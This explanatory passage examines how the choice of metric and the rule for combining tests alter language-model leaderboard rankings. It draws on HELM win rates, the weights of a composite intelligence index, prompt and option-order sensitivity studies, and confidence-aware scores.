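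These surveys can't show whether a better-argued metric would have changed the order of the systems, because nobody re-scored the entries. In a contest with an unexplained metric, the winner may be far enough ahead to come first on every reasonable metric. A well-argued metric doesn't guarantee a stable ranking either. The organisers of the 2017 tweet contest explained why they chose macro recall, but accuracy would have produced a different winner. Finding out how often the choice of metric changes the ranking would require the stored predictions from all 42 contests.

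### Combining several tests

A leaderboard that covers several tests also needs a rule for combining them, and this rule can change the winner even if the metric for each test stays the same. Suppose three models take a reading test and a coding test, both scored by accuracy in percent:

| Model | Reading | Coding | Plain mean | Weighted mean (60% reading) | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
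| P | 60 | 70 | 65.0 | 64.0 | 0.50 |
| Q | 70 | 56 | 63.0 | 64.4 | 0.75 |
| R | 65 | 50 | 57.5 | 59.0 | 0.25 |

P ranks first on the plain mean, which GLUE and SuperGLUE use. Q ranks first on a weighted mean if reading has more than 58% of the weight. A model's mean win rate is the share of the other models it beats on each test, averaged over the tests. Q beats both rivals on reading and one of the two on coding, so its mean win rate is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, the highest of the three.

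Win rates can combine tests that use different scales. In a plain mean, a test with widely spread scores has more influence, which is why P's 14-point lead in coding outweighs Q's 10-point lead in reading. But a win rate depends on which other models are in the table. Without R, P and Q win one test each and tie at 0.50. If a slightly weaker copy of P, scoring 59 and 69, replaces R, P leads Q by 0.75 to 0.50, even though P's and Q's answers haven't changed.

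*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) introduced HELM, a large collection of tests from Stanford whose leaderboard ranked models by their mean win rate on 16 core scenarios. *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, 2023) re-analysed the results for 37 models and found that the top two, OpenAI's davinci2 and Cohere XXL, changed places depending on whether the table included Cohere Medium, a weaker model. A smaller model tends to be slightly worse at everything than a larger one from the same family, so including it adds a win for the larger one on every test, while a rival beats it only on some. Perlitz and colleagues expect this to be common, since companies usually release models in several sizes.

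A developer could also exploit the effect by submitting many copies of its own model, each altered to get one more answer wrong on every test. Perlitz and colleagues illustrate this with a model that scores 12, 12 and 8 on three tests and another that scores 10 on all three. The first model wins two of the three tests. Adding a model that scores 9 on all three ties the original two at a mean win rate of 0.67. Adding a second such model puts the model with three 10s ahead, 0.78 to 0.67.

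Leaving out a result can also raise a model's rank, because HELM averages over only the scenarios for which the model has a score. A model with win rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 has a mean of 0.6. If its developer doesn't report the third, its mean is 0.9, and it ranks above a model with 0.8 on all three.

Perlitz and colleagues also tested how much the ranking depends on which tests HELM includes, by drawing tests at random from its set 1,000 times. The top two models had a 22% chance of swapping places when HELM grouped related data sets into scenarios, and a 14% chance when each data set counted separately. Even with all of HELM's questions, neighbouring models often swapped places when the researchers resampled the questions, though models two places apart seldom did. They concluded that it was pointless to discuss which model was best on HELM. That conclusion depends partly on treating HELM's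 tests as a random sample from a larger set of equally suitable ones. A user who cares about exactly those 16 scenarios can ignore the variation from the choice of tests, but not from the choice of questions.

### Several metrics side by side

HELM reported more than the mean win rate. Liang and colleagues evaluated 30 models on seven kinds of metric: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. With 16 scenarios, this gives 112 combinations, of which they could measure 98. They measured robustness as a model's worst accuracy after changes to the input such as added typos, and fairness in the same way, using changes such as a switch of dialect.

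Accuracy, robustness and fairness were strongly correlated across models, and OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was best on all three. But there were large exceptions to this correlation. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the 530-billion-parameter model TNLG v2 ranked third on accuracy with 72.6%, but fell to 38.9% when the inputs were altered. Calibration had no consistent relationship with accuracy. More accurate models were worse calibrated on HellaSwag but better calibrated on OpenBookQA.

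### A weighted index in late 2026

Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into its Intelligence Index, which gives a quarter of the weight each to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. At the launch of version 5 in October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported the following leaders:

| Part | Weight | Leader | Leader's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1812 Elo |
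| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 5% | Gemini 4 Argon | 78% |
| GDP.pdf (long documents) | 5% | Muse Wonder Full | 33% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 | 46% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 67% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | GPT-6 Astra | 63% |
| CritPt v2, hard questions (physics) | 10% | GPT-6 Astra | 72% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 (facts) | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 |
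| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% |

Opus 5.5 is first overall with 58 points, and GPT-6 Astra is second with 57. Opus 5.5 leads on three of the nine parts, and five other models lead on the other six. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads on Terminal-Bench 4.0, although its total is only 46.

The order of the top two depends on the weights. Opus 5.5 leads Astra by 4 points on HLE-Diamond and trails it by 11 on CritPt. Moving the 10% weight from HLE-Diamond to CritPt would shift the totals by 1.5 points in Astra's favor, probably enough to put Astra first. This estimate is approximate because the totals are rounded and Astra's CritPt score comes from a lower effort setting than its total.

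The way scores are scaled also acts as a weight, though less visibly. AA-Briefcase gives an Elo rating, a score based on head-to-head comparisons. According to Artificial Analysis, the index converts this rating to a share with the formula (Elo − 500)/2000. At the benchmark's weight in the index, a lead of 100 Elo points is worth 0.75 index points. A different divisor would change that value just as a different weight would.

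Changing the tests in the index had a larger effect than upgrading the model graders. When the tests changed, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points in the previous version to 12 in version 5. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the grader models on some tests and found that the ranking stayed largely the same.

A total is also a poor guide to a model's strengths. Sebastian Raschka's gallery of these results lists Mistral Large 4 with a total of 26.0, including 40.6 for office work and 13.0 for science. A model that scored 26.0 in all four categories would have the same rank.

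By November, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65 points. GPT-6.2 Astra was second but was ahead of Fable on Terminal-Bench-Science, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks Astra first on another composite benchmark, although the model was weak at software engineering. That benchmark used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. The two composites use different tasks, so their disagreement can't be attributed to the scoring rule.

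### What one number hides

Within a single classification test, the average can hide a weak class, as it did for both official winners of the tweet contest. Class recalls are also useful for predicting precision on new data, as Opitz points out:

precision ≈ recall × expected share of the class / share of items the system assigns to the class

The email system from the first section has a recall of 0.60 on complaints. If it sorts a new mailbox where about 10% of the emails are complaints, and it flags 8% of them, its precision should be about 0.60 × 0.10/0.08 = 0.75. This estimate doesn't require labeling the new emails, but it fails if they are harder to classify than the old ones. A score averaged over classes isn't enough to make the estimate, because it doesn't give the recall on complaints.

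**Prompts and option order.** *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) tested nine open models with ten differently worded prompts, different orders of the answer options, and five random seeds, and reported each model's range of accuracies instead of one figure. On AGIEval, a set of exam questions, Yi-1.5 34B ranged from 60.6% to 71.1% and Llama-3 70B from 68.8% to 72.4%. The two models look almost equal on their best results, which developers often emphasize when they release a model, but Llama-3 leads by 8.2 points on their worst.

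On MMLU-Pro, Nalbandyan and colleagues put every correct answer at the same letter, first A, then B and so on, and the models' accuracy varied by 4 to 13.5 points. This test is harsher than a random shuffle because it favors a model that tends to choose the letter being used. Llama-3.1 405B's lead over Llama-3.1 70B ranged from 1 point (70.5% to 69.5%) to 12 (75% to 63%), so the ranking of these two models did not change.

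They also measured a consistency rate, the share of pairs of answers to the same question that agree. If a model answers B in eight of ten runs and C in the other two, 29 of the 45 pairs agree, or 64%. The rate doesn't depend on whether the answers are right. With random seeds, the most consistent model on both MMLU-Pro and AGIEval was Qwen-2 7B, the smallest of the nine, despite its low accuracy.

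Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, asked four models the same multiple-choice questions with the options rotated through every position. The flip rate is the share of questions on which a model's choice changes between rotations. The position spread is the standard deviation of the model's recall across the positions of the correct answer, so a high value means that it does better when the answer is in certain places. These are the results on 1,140 MMLU questions:

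| Model | Accuracy, % | Flip rate, % | Position spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5 | 22.5 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8 | 20.3 | 2.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3 | 31.2 | 2.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1 | 54.7 | 5.56 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 is first on accuracy and position spread, but GPT-4.1 mini has the lowest flip rate. Both gaps between these two models are under 3 points, so chance could explain the reversal. Claude Haiku 4.5 gets only 15.5% of its answers wrong but changes its choice on 22.5% of the questions. So on at least 7% of the questions, it must choose the right answer in one order and a wrong one in another.

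Improving one of these measures doesn't necessarily improve the others. When Hanna and Feng told Llama to reason before answering, its accuracy rose by 6.5 points and its position spread fell from 5.56 to 0.81, but its flip rate barely changed. When GPT-4.1 mini first wrote an answer without seeing the options and a model then matched that answer to one of them, it became more stable, with no significant change in accuracy. When a program instead matched such answers to the options by wording and meaning, the flip rate fell to zero because the options' order no longer mattered, but accuracy fell sharply. Stability alone is therefore a poor basis for a ranking.

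Metrics that use only the final label also ignore how sure a model is. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, used the outputs of nine systems that estimate the probability that an online comment is toxic. They copied each system's outputs and rounded every probability in the copy to 0 or 1. The original and rounded outputs had the same F1 score, because computing F1 involves the same rounding. A probability of 0.51 for a toxic comment therefore counts the same toward F1 as a probability of 0.99.

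They then checked whether other metrics ranked the nine originals above the nine copies, on a scale where 1 means that every original is ahead of every copy. F1 scored 0.50. AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, reached 0.90. The mean absolute error between the probability and the true label reached only 0.38, although most copies do worse on this metric too according to the paper's text. The low figure makes sense because rounding a correct 0.8 up to 1 reduces the error. When they rounded the copies only where the system was wrong, the mean absolute error reached 0.86 and AUC 0.94, while F1 stayed at 0.50.

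On the nine original systems, the rank correlation with accuracy was 0.90 for AUC and 0.77 for F1. The true labels weren't public, so Levtsov and Ustalov used the majority vote of the nine systems instead, which favors systems that agree with the others.

A single score can include confidence and stability if its designers build them in. Artificial Analysis does this in its Decision Index, which covers models that choose from fixed options and give a probability for each. If p is the probability of the chosen option and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score for a question is

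50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²)

A right answer that the model gives a probability of 0.9 scores 99.5, and a wrong one scores 9.5. At a probability of 0.5, the scores are 87.5 and 37.5. Another 15% of the index measures whether a model's decision stays the same when the options are reordered or the wording changes. The index captures more than accuracy does, but its designers still have to choose the weights.

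### The case for a single score

A buyer usually has to choose one model and may not have time to study nine tests. Artificial Analysis acknowledges that its Intelligence Index has limits and may not apply to every use, but argues that it is the most useful summary for comparing language models. A buyer with a specific use in mind can do better with the published scores on the individual tests, for example by looking mainly at the two coding tests when choosing a model for programming.

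A single score also limits cherry-picking. If two equally good models are scored on five independent metrics, each has a 97% chance of leading on at least one, and its developer can advertise that one. Real metrics are correlated, so the chance is lower, but it still grows with the number of metrics. Even with a single metric, developers can cherry-pick by choosing the most flattering prompt, as the results for Yi-1.5 show.

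Fixing the metric and the prompts before anyone sees the results prevents people from choosing them to suit the results. Organisers can also commit to two or three metrics in advance instead of one. The drawback is that teams will tune their systems for whatever the organisers announce.

Opitz recommends naming several winners, which is less convenient for a buyer but makes clear that the choice depends on what the buyer needs. If there has to be one winner, Opitz suggests averaging a well-motivated set of metrics.

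Declaring ties avoids ranking models on differences that are too small to trust. Perlitz and colleagues divide HELM's ranking into tiers: first place, places 2 to 4, 5 to 9, 10 to 19, and 20 and below. They test a new model on 20 examples, then 50, 200, 1,000 and finally all of them, stopping as soon as the model is clearly too weak for the higher tiers. Most of the computation therefore goes into separating the strongest models, where a wrong order matters most. For seven models not used to design the procedure, the ranks were close to those from the full benchmark, with up to 200 times less computation.

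Buyers can then choose within a tier on other grounds, such as price. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on the Intelligence Index but costs the most per task of 73 models, at $26.54. In the October results, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 3 points less than Opus 5.5 and cost about an eighth as much per task.
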